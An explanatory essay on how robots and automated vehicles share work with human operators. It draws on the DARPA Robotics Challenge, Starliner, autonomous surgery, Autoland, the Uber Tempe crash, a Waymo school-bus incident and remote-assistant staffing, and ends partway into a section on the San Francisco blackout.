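Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependence, where a task is impossible without help, from soft dependence, where help makes it go better. A robot that can lift 50 pounds needs a second lifter for anything heavier. A colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is useful but not necessary. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they handle soft dependence, but they did not measure this.

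Relying on help also creates new needs. A guide dog makes up for its owner's lack of sight, but the owner needs a way to tell the dog where to go. A robot with a remote operator needs a radio link, and its designers have to decide what the robot does when the link fails.

### Opening a door in a damaged building

Opening a door is a good test of Johnson and colleagues' interdependence table. Knight (2015) reported in *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* that a doorknob defeated some of the world's most advanced rescue robots. The table breaks a task into steps and uses colours to rate each party's ability to do a step or help with it. For the party doing the step, green means reliable, yellow means less than perfectly reliable, orange means some ability but not enough, and red means no ability. For the helper, green means help could make the step more efficient, yellow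 means help could make it more reliable, orange means the step requires help, and red means the helper can do nothing.

The table below applies these colours to a walking robot whose operator is outside the building. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | Robot doing the step | Operator helping | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Yellow: may miss it in dust or bad light | Yellow: can mark it on the screen | A camera image, and a way to correct the handle's position |
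| Decide whether to open the door | Orange: can measure heat but can't judge the danger behind | Orange: must make the decision | Readings and images, and a pause until the operator approves |
| Walk to the door | Green: reliable on a clear floor | Green: can point out a shorter way | A display of the planned path |
| Grasp and turn the handle | Yellow: hand may be slightly out of place | Yellow: can adjust the hand | A preview of the grasp, and a way to change it |
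| Pull the door open | Yellow: may not recognize a jammed door | Yellow: can suggest another method | Force readings, and controls for trying again |
| Keep its balance as the door moves | Yellow: may fall if the door sticks | Red: commands arrive too late | Automatic balance, and a warning to the operator |
| Step through the frame | Yellow: may catch a shoulder | Yellow: can see the contact and free the robot | An automatic pause on contact, and control of single joints |

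The colours show where engineers should spend their effort. Nobody can help the robot keep its balance, so the robot itself must do that reliably. If its weight were concentrated one metre above its feet and it began to tip from rest, its lean would grow to about two and a half times its original size in half a second. An operator with a half-second delay would be responding to the earlier, smaller lean. But the robot must wait for the operator to decide whether to open the door, so a lost link will stop the mission there, and the engineers should make sure the robot stops in a safe place.

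In the four steps that are yellow in both columns, help is optional but valuable. If the robot has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each step, it completes all four in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of attempts. An operator who rescues 80% of the failures raises the success rate to 98% for each step and 92% for all four. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is reasonable if the robot misses a handle but not if it falls.

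A full table also covers the reverse arrangement, in which the operator does the step and the robot helps. For example, the operator might position the robot's hand while the robot checks whether its arm can reach. Johnson and colleagues built a display for this that drew a virtual arm on the screen before the real one moved, green if the position was possible and red if it was not.

They used this display in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams operated a simulated humanoid robot through a link with a delay of at least half a second. Their team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), came first with 52 of 60 points, and the next team scored 39. In five runs of picking up a hose and attaching it to a tap, the operators gave 99% of their arm commands with the virtual arm. The other 1% moved joints directly, and three of the five runs would have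 failed without that option.

The team had first tried to automate the grasp as a fixed script that the operator couldn't check, and it failed repeatedly. They then let the operator preview, change, repeat or skip each action. In the five hose runs at the competition, eight of the 50 scripts failed, and the operators recovered from all eight. At that 16% failure rate, only about 17% of runs with ten scripts each (0.84¹⁰) would have had no failures.

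The result supports the method, but IHMC's robot still fell 12 times, and the evidence comes from the team that invented the method. IHMC may also have won because its walking software was better or its operators were more skilled.

### The DARPA Robotics Challenge finals

The simulation was the first phase of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which wanted robots that could help after disasters such as the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. At the finals in California in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris and climb stairs.

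According to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy*, 23 teams competed, 19 scored points and ten scored more than half the available points. Three teams completed all eight tasks. The South Korean team KAIST won, and IHMC came second. IHMC came first or second in each phase of the competition, as Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) noted in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge*.

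DARPA degraded communications to imitate a disaster. During the indoor tasks, a fast link cut out for up to half a minute at a time, leaving only a slow one that carried 9,600 bits a second. At that speed, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes about 42 seconds to arrive, so nobody could steer a robot's every movement over the slow link.

In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected the teams' own reports of what went right and wrong. No robot was fully autonomous or fully teleoperated. On most teams, operators pointed out objects such as a valve. The robots kept their own balance and planned their own footsteps, which operators could correct.

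More human involvement did not reliably lead to better results. The Robot Report describes IHMC's system as a sliding scale on which the operator took over when the robot had trouble. The German team NimbRo used more direct control, with nine people controlling the robot during different tasks, and came fourth. TRACLabs kept its operator involved as much as possible and came ninth. These teams also had different robots, so the ranking can't show which way of sharing the work was best.

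Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors. Each error led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people had to rescue the robot. Atkeson and colleagues entered the competition thinking the robots were the problem, but came away thinking the operators were the source of the robots' good performance and also of many of their failures. They blame time pressure for some of the errors. The reports were voluntary and don't count the mistakes that operators prevented, so they can't show whether people did more good than harm.

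Atkeson and colleagues also took part, with a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University that chose not to hurry. The team finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit. Over two days, its robot scored 14 of a possible 16 points without a fall or a reset. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues credit this result to software that detected an approaching failure, stopped the robot and let a remote supervisor intervene. At a rehearsal, the robot caught the padding around its head on a door frame as it stepped sideways. The software detected an unexpected sideways force and kept both feet on the ground. During the drilling task, the robot nearly pushed itself over, but the software froze it and the operator moved it back into balance.

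TRACLabs's robot fell while getting out of the car and leaked hydraulic fluid, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge*. No two-legged robot that fell got up again. Only two of the teams that attempted every task would have got through both days without people physically rescuing their robots. A software bug that extensive testing had missed contributed to IHMC's fall on the stairs, so operators were not the only cause of these failures.

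Dependence on the link to human operators also caused trouble for CHIMP, Carnegie Mellon's other robot, which lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think the robot could easily have stopped by itself or even driven the whole course. In Zilberstein's terms, it was a weak system because it was safe only if a person responded.

The finals are good evidence that robots of that period needed people, but weaker evidence that partnership beats autonomy, since no team entered a fully autonomous robot for comparison. The technology has since improved, and several walking robots can now get up after a fall. The human side of the partnership has probably changed less. Boston Engineering's *Summary of Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Research and Findings* (2022) attributes success in the competition partly to technique and training, and recommends using fewer operators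 or dividing the work among them by function to help them keep track of the situation.

### When Starliner's thrusters failed

Boeing's Starliner capsule can fly to the International Space Station and dock without a pilot. On 6 June 2024, during its first flight with a crew, five of the 28 small thrusters on its service module stopped working as it approached the station. For a time the capsule could control its motion in only some directions. The NASA astronaut Butch Wilmore flew it by hand near the station. Controllers in Houston then asked him to let go of the controls while they reset the thrusters, and four of the five recovered. The computer completed the approach and docked the capsule.

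Nobody was hurt, but NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, classed the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category. The rescue depended on a pilot who could hold the capsule in position, engineers who could restart hardware remotely, and a computer that could take control back afterwards. This smooth transfer of control in both directions is a strong example for advocates of partnership.

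The return flight supports the case for flying without a crew. NASA judged it too risky to bring Wilmore and his colleague Suni Williams home in the capsule, so in September Starliner undocked and landed in New Mexico with nobody on board. A pilot can save a failing spacecraft but can also die in it. If the machine can do the job alone, or with help from the ground, it may be safest to have nobody on board.

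### When a helper makes things worse

Opponents of partnership can point to its drawbacks even where people clearly have something to contribute. Signals take time to travel, and operators then need time to understand them. Skilled operators are expensive, and those on the DARPA teams still made errors after months of practice. Waiting for approval also slows the robot's work, which matters if it is looking for survivors.

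Human error becomes more important as the robot improves. In the example of the four yellow steps at the door, if the operator rescues 80% of failures but also spoils 2% of the steps that would have gone well, the success rate for each step is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 96.2%. The chance of completing all four steps falls from 92% to 86%, which is still much better than the robot's 66% alone. The operator would have to spoil about 9% of good steps to cancel out the benefit of the help.

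If engineers improve the robot until it succeeds at 99% of steps, the operator can raise that success rate by at most 0.8 percentage points. The operator then does more harm than good by spoiling more than about 0.8% of the steps the robot would have completed successfully. An interface that helped with the old robot could therefore be harmful with the new one, even if the operator is as good as before. Designers can let the operator intervene only when the robot stops or asks for help. This prevents most needless interference, but it also prevents the operator from correcting mistakes the robot makes with high confidence.

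### A gallbladder robot that worked alone

Surgery is a good test of whether robots still need people, because tissue varies between patients and mistakes can be fatal. In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that their system, SRT-H, had carried out a substantial part of a gallbladder removal. It located, clipped and cut the duct and the artery in a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded on all eight gallbladders in the test without human intervention, though more slowly than a surgeon.

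SRT-H uses two neural networks. The first uses camera images to choose the next step and gives an instruction in words, such as to grip the gallbladder. If a movement has gone wrong, it issues a correction, such as moving an arm to the left. The second network turns the images and the instruction into movements of the surgical instruments. The researchers trained the system on examples of people doing the work.

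The gallbladders came from pigs and were ex vivo (outside a living body). They did not bleed or move with breathing, and a wrong cut could not harm a patient. Eight successes are also too few to rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed in 31% of such operations would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding eight times in a row. By the zero-failure bound, the gallbladder robot would need about 750 operations without a failure to show that it fails less often than the robots in Lavery and colleagues' prostate operations.

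Even so, SRT-H seriously challenges the claim that machines can't adapt to the variation in real tissue. It is also easier to work with than many less capable robots. It generates its own instructions in ordinary language, so a surgeon can read what it is about to do and correct it in ordinary language too. The researchers used language partly to make the robot more capable by itself, but this also made it easier to observe, predict and direct.

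### When the machine is the fallback

Emergency autoland reverses the usual partnership, in which a person stands by in case the machine fails. The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland for a light aircraft in 2020. If the pilot becomes incapacitated, a passenger can activate the system with a button, or it can activate itself. It chooses an airport based on weather, runway and fuel, broadcasts its plans over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

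Passengers who can't fly have no better alternative, so the system does not have to match a good pilot to be worth having. Its task is also narrow, the aircraft's design is known, and the runways and terrain are already in its database. This is a strong case for machine autonomy, though the system depends on people on the ground to clear other aircraft out of the way.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers on board. The system activated itself. The pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but they chose to leave it on, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver. Its synthetic voice had announced pilot incapacitation over the radio, so people on the ground knew where the aircraft was going but were misinformed about the crew's condition.

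## Do people catch the robot's mistakes?

Designers of most robots, unlike those of emergency autoland, count on a person to step in when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find this so hard. Her paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but its argument applies equally to driverless cars being tested.

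### What automation leaves for people

The argument is that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which often include handling abnormal conditions. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires skill. Experienced operators can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner, unsure whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Taking over also requires more skill than usual because something is already wrong with the plant. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were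 relying on operators who had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would never get that practice.

Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't get that preparation.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Companies also often install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the operator can't check each decision as the computer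 makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A more reliable robot can make its operator's job harder, because an operator who steps in once a year doesn't stay in practice the way one who steps in every hour does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in operator training.

### Awareness, bias and skill

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on, what it means and what will probably happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the lorry ahead at once, but may not know that a motorcycle has been approaching from behind for the last ten seconds.

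Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

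The evidence on skill decay only partly supports Bainbridge's argument. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and fly by hand quite well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. These pilots had all learned to fly by hand, so the study can't show how well someone who had only ever supervised automation would cope.

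### Taking back the wheel

Experiments on drivers test most directly whether people can take over in time. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself, and may read or play a game. When something blocks the lane ahead, the car sounds a takeover request. The time budget is how long the driver has before the car reaches the obstacle, and the takeover time is how long the driver needs to start braking or steering. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels 210 metres in a seven-second budget.

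The time drivers need to take back control from an automated car varies widely. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, summarizes a meta-analysis, co-written by a SWOV researcher, of 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or tablet, and were quicker if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Times also varied most between drivers in the conditions with slow averages. A system designed for the average driver will therefore give some people far too little time.

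Drivers can take over quickly but still handle the car badly. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers in more urgent scenarios reacted sooner but handled the car more harshly and less well. They also needed longer to complete the takeover, including the recovery after the manoeuvre. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites several studies in which drivers with better situation awareness did not take over any better, as measured by the risk of collision or how far the car strayed. More aware drivers put their hands back on the wheel sooner, but in complex situations they did not always decide sooner what to do. Mental load and stress seemed to matter more. It is unsettled whether automation leaves drivers with a suitable mental load, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving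 on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the findings on partial automation as mixed.

Giving drivers more warning may help only up to a point. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, researchers who had reviewed 100 articles suggest that results first improve as drivers get more time to take control, then get worse because a driver with too much time becomes less alert. They offer this curve as a starting point for research and have not measured it. An early warning also requires the car to detect the problem early.

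In a simulator, nobody can get hurt, and volunteers expect something to happen within the hour, whereas an owner may drive for months without an emergency. That expectation probably makes volunteers more alert than real drivers, though real danger might also sharpen a driver's reactions. Simulator experiments also usually measure how people respond to an explicit request to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which uses records of ordinary driving, points out that many drivers step in without any request, so their response times can't be measured from one. A robot also won't request help when it confidently misjudges a situation.

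In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag. The researchers had explained the system's limits to some drivers, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed into the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A camera that only checks where a driver is looking would not have detected this problem.

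### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's own self-driving system, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street lights were on, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed, and she had taken drugs that can impair judgement. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the timeline.

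| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that it is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will continue along the next lane |
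| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle in the car's path, it is too late to steer around her, and the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

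Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to act, but it did not alert the operator when this second began. If the collision was still unavoidable afterwards, the software would not brake hard to soften the impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, assuming the brakes reached full force at once.

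Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with it switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

This left the operator to handle the emergency. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, but her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. For 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, and could probably have avoided the crash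 or reduced its force.

The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means checking a system too little because it usually works. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. She was also not the only operator to break the rule against using phones. Uber caught 18 operators doing so between April 2017 and February 2018, although it seldom checked its in-car videos, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation.

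Uber's supervision made such behaviour easier. In the autumn of 2017 the company replaced two-person crews with single operators, after a new tablet had made it simpler to record unusual events. The operator then had no colleague who could watch the road or object to the phone. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of this operator before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance.

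About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned the operator that the software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. In the crash itself, the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. According to the simulation, the Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, which is still too late for an operator who needs three seconds to respond. Automatic braking was therefore the only backup fast enough for an operator who wasn't watching.

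The case doesn't show how often people catch a test car's mistakes, because an accident investigation finds a mistake that nobody caught, and a successful intervention may be recorded only in a company's log.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and nobody was hurt.

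The car had behaved as advocates of collaborative control would want. It stopped, detected its own uncertainty and asked a specific question. If nobody had answered, it would presumably have stayed where it was, which was correct. The weak point of guarantees like the one Ren and colleagues derived for robots that ask for help is that they assume the person chooses correctly.

The NTSB's preliminary account does not explain why the assistant was wrong. The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have been overloaded or in a hurry. It is also unclear whether automation bias played a part, since the car's question did not recommend an answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did, so people who could see the bus directly did no better than the assistant in Michigan. That doesn't excuse the mistake, but it shows that a robot can ask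 a person for help and still get the wrong answer.

### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines whether combining people with AI usually helps, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports each difference in performance as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the results.

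On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

In one experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also judge when to trust the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

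If this carried over to robots, people would help an immature robot and hinder a mature one, as in the arithmetic about an operator who spoils some of the steps a robot would have completed. But the evidence is only loosely relevant. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options, such as classifying an image, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Helping a robot through a jammed door is a different kind of task. The analysis also excluded tasks that people or AI could not do alone, where partnership may be most useful. And it compared average performance, while a person supervising a safety-critical robot mainly has to prevent rare disasters. The Austin case is closer to these experiments than Tempe is, because the assistant had to classify a scene and made the final decision.

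*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the same 74 papers and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The studies typically gave people one session, with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies included feedback. With it, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (0.12), and without it they tended to do worse (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Results were then clearly worse without feedback (−0.31) and better with it (0.30), though the second figure is very uncertain.

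Berger and colleagues caution that none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Their explanation is still plausible, because people can't learn when to trust a machine if they never find out when it was wrong. This is a problem for anyone supervising a robot that rarely makes mistakes, because they have few mistakes to learn from.

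### Would a more active role help?

Advocates of partnership, including the developers of coactive design, can reply that cases like Tempe show the failure of passive monitoring and are not evidence against real teamwork. The reply fits Tempe well, since Uber gave its operator almost nothing to do and then relied on her to act within seconds. But in Austin, the assistant had an active role and got it wrong. Most participants in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed were active too, since they made the final decision. Giving people something to do is therefore not enough by itself, and the details of the task matter.

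Experimental evidence suggests that regular practice helps. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. For the first 40 minutes, they detected few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and they detected significantly more failures after the automation took over again. This supports Bainbridge's proposal to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. A driverless car with nobody on board offers no such opportunity, so its remote staff would have to practise in a simulator. Bainbridge warned that a simulator cannot reproduce unknown faults, so trainers have to teach general strategies for handling them.

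Training can also make people check more carefully. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), some of the 24 participants experienced rare failures of a computer aid while learning to run a simulated plant. They later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though they could still miss its mistakes. The study was small and did not show how long the effect lasts. People may well become less careful again if they go years without seeing a robot fail.

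Under shared control, a person and a machine steer at the same time, and each can sense what the other is doing. Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested this in *Sharing Control With Haptics* with 42 people, who drove around curves in a simulator while an automatic controller applied gentle forces to the steering wheel. Their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller than when they steered alone, but it was 35% smaller when the controller steered without them. Keeping people involved therefore made ordinary driving less accurate than leaving it to the controller. That loss of accuracy would be worthwhile only if people caught enough of the controller's mistakes, and results from ordinary curves can't show whether they would.

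An active role can also give people more work without making the system safer. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer's. In another study, people controlled a single process better by hand, but in a simulated cockpit, which was more complex, they did better with an autopilot.

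The evidence on displays is also mixed. IHMC's operators rescued many failed actions in the DARPA competition because they could preview and change what their robot was about to do. The reminders in the test-track experiment kept drivers looking at the road, but not all of them acted. This may be because the previews, unlike the reminders, gave people a decision to make. But people are also more likely to rescue a robot that waits for them than a car that keeps moving. Bainbridge also warned that if a display is so clear that operators never have to think about it, they may learn too little about the plant to manage when the display fails.

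Dividing a task in advance, so that each party does only the part it does better, is probably closest to what advocates of partnership recommend. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments of this kind. On average, the combination did better than either party alone (0.22), but the result was far from statistically significant.

None of these experiments involved a robot working among the public. After the Tempe crash, Uber put two operators back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alerted both the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB judged that these measures began to address the problem, but it reported no figures on whether operators became more attentive. Uber also stopped holding back the brakes in an emergency and kept the Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, so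 it no longer relied on the operator alone.

People do catch mistakes that no procedure covers, though studies of failure easily overlook this. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation all depend on variation in how people work, which safety specialists too often treat as a liability to eliminate. Bainbridge similarly thought that people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure.

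She decided who should respond to a failure by how quickly it develops. If it develops within a few seconds, the machine must respond automatically, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the system. A person can handle a failure that leaves several minutes to work out what is happening. By this test, Uber was wrong to rely on its operator to respond in the last second in Tempe. Waymo was right to involve a person in Austin because the car was stationary and could wait for an answer.

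Waymo could have used that time to have a second assistant confirm any "no" to the car's question, since a wrong "no" put children at risk while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed the car briefly. If each assistant independently gave a wrong "no" for 2% of such buses, both would do so for only four in 10,000. As with redundant sensors, though, a shared cause such as a blurred image could mislead them both. The car could also keep checking the bus after getting an answer, and stay stopped for as long as it detected an extended stop arm.

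## How many robots can one person support?

Asking a second assistant to confirm an answer takes more staff time, which is limited at a company with thousands of cars. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That ratio works only if most cars need no help most of the time. Two months earlier, a power cut in San Francisco had led many Waymo cars to request help at once, and the company could not keep up.

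### From the car's question to the answer

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how their remote staff work. All but Tesla replied that these staff advise the vehicle and never drive it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, compared its specialists to the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers.

Waymo's letter describes how a car requests help. When the car's software encounters something ambiguous, such as an obstacle it might drive around, it sends a question to a matching system, which passes it to an available assistant certified for that type of request. The assistant looks at the scene and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path. The car checks the suggestion against its current sensor data and can reject or postpone it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. The assistant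 then takes the next question from any car in the fleet.

An exchange between a car and an assistant takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers. About half of the assistants work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. Only the US-based staff deal with collisions and the police.

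A teleoperator, by contrast, has to keep reacting to what happens. Tesla's operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, can nudge a car a short distance or reboot its systems. As a last resort they can drive it, but they can take control only when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't exceed 10 mph. If signals take a quarter of a second each way, a car moving at 10 mph travels about 2.2 metres after something appears before even an instant reaction reaches it. At 65 mph, it would travel more than 14 metres. Teleoperation also occupies one person for as long as it lasts.

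Waymo gives its typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticizes the longer delay and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But when a stationary car is waiting for a yes or no, an extra tenth of a second makes almost no difference, because the assistant needs seconds to understand the picture. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin was in Michigan, not at one of the centres abroad.

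The senator's report makes a stronger point about secrecy. None of the seven companies would disclose how often its vehicles need help, which is the figure that would show whether the need for people is disappearing. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially, but gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. Its software has evidently improved at getting round obstacles, but the total number of remote interactions may not have fallen.

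Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on the time assistants spend per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and in February the cars made about 400,000 trips a week. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could average at most 1.8 minutes per trip. The true figure is probably much lower, because assistants also check whether cars are clean and need spare time for busy periods.

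### The fan-out formula

Researchers in human-robot interaction call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two times. Neglect time (NT) measures a robot's neglect tolerance, and interaction time (IT) is how long a person spends helping the robot once it needs attention. While one robot runs unattended, the person can help NT/IT others, so

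fan-out = NT/IT + 1.

Suppose that each of 3,000 cars sends one request for help every two hours and that each answer takes 30 seconds. The neglect time is 7,170 seconds, so the fan-out is 7,170/30 + 1, or 240, and on average 12.5 people are busy. Now suppose that a blackout causes 1,000 of the cars to send a request every five minutes. The neglect time falls to 270 seconds and the fan-out to 10, so those cars alone need 100 people. The table also shows the effect of longer answers. All the figures are illustrative, since Waymo keeps the real ones confidential.

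| Situation | Cars | Time between questions | Time per answer | Fan-out | Assistants busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 3,000 | 2 hours | 30 seconds | 240 | 12.5 |
| Ordinary day, harder questions | 3,000 | 2 hours | 2 minutes | 60 | 50 |
| Blackout | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | 10 | 100 |
| Blackout, harder questions | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 2.5 | 400 |

A company needs more staff than the average workload requires, because requests arrive unevenly. The standard formula for queues assumes random arrivals and widely varying answer times. By that formula, cars would wait about 50 seconds on average with 13 assistants on the ordinary day, and a fraction of a second with 20.

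The formula also leaves out the time a robot spends waiting while the operator works out what is happening. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising several drones, the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67%.

A small staff can support many cars because the cars rarely need help at the same time. A blackout can make many of them need help at once, just as a power surge can make redundant computers fail together. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a question during the blackout, and about eight of them stay busy with the 2,000 unaffected cars. The remaining 62 can answer 124 questions a minute, so each affected car gets an answer about every eight minutes instead of every five, and spends the extra three minutes standing still. At any moment,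 about 380 cars are waiting, many of them at junctions.

### The San Francisco blackout

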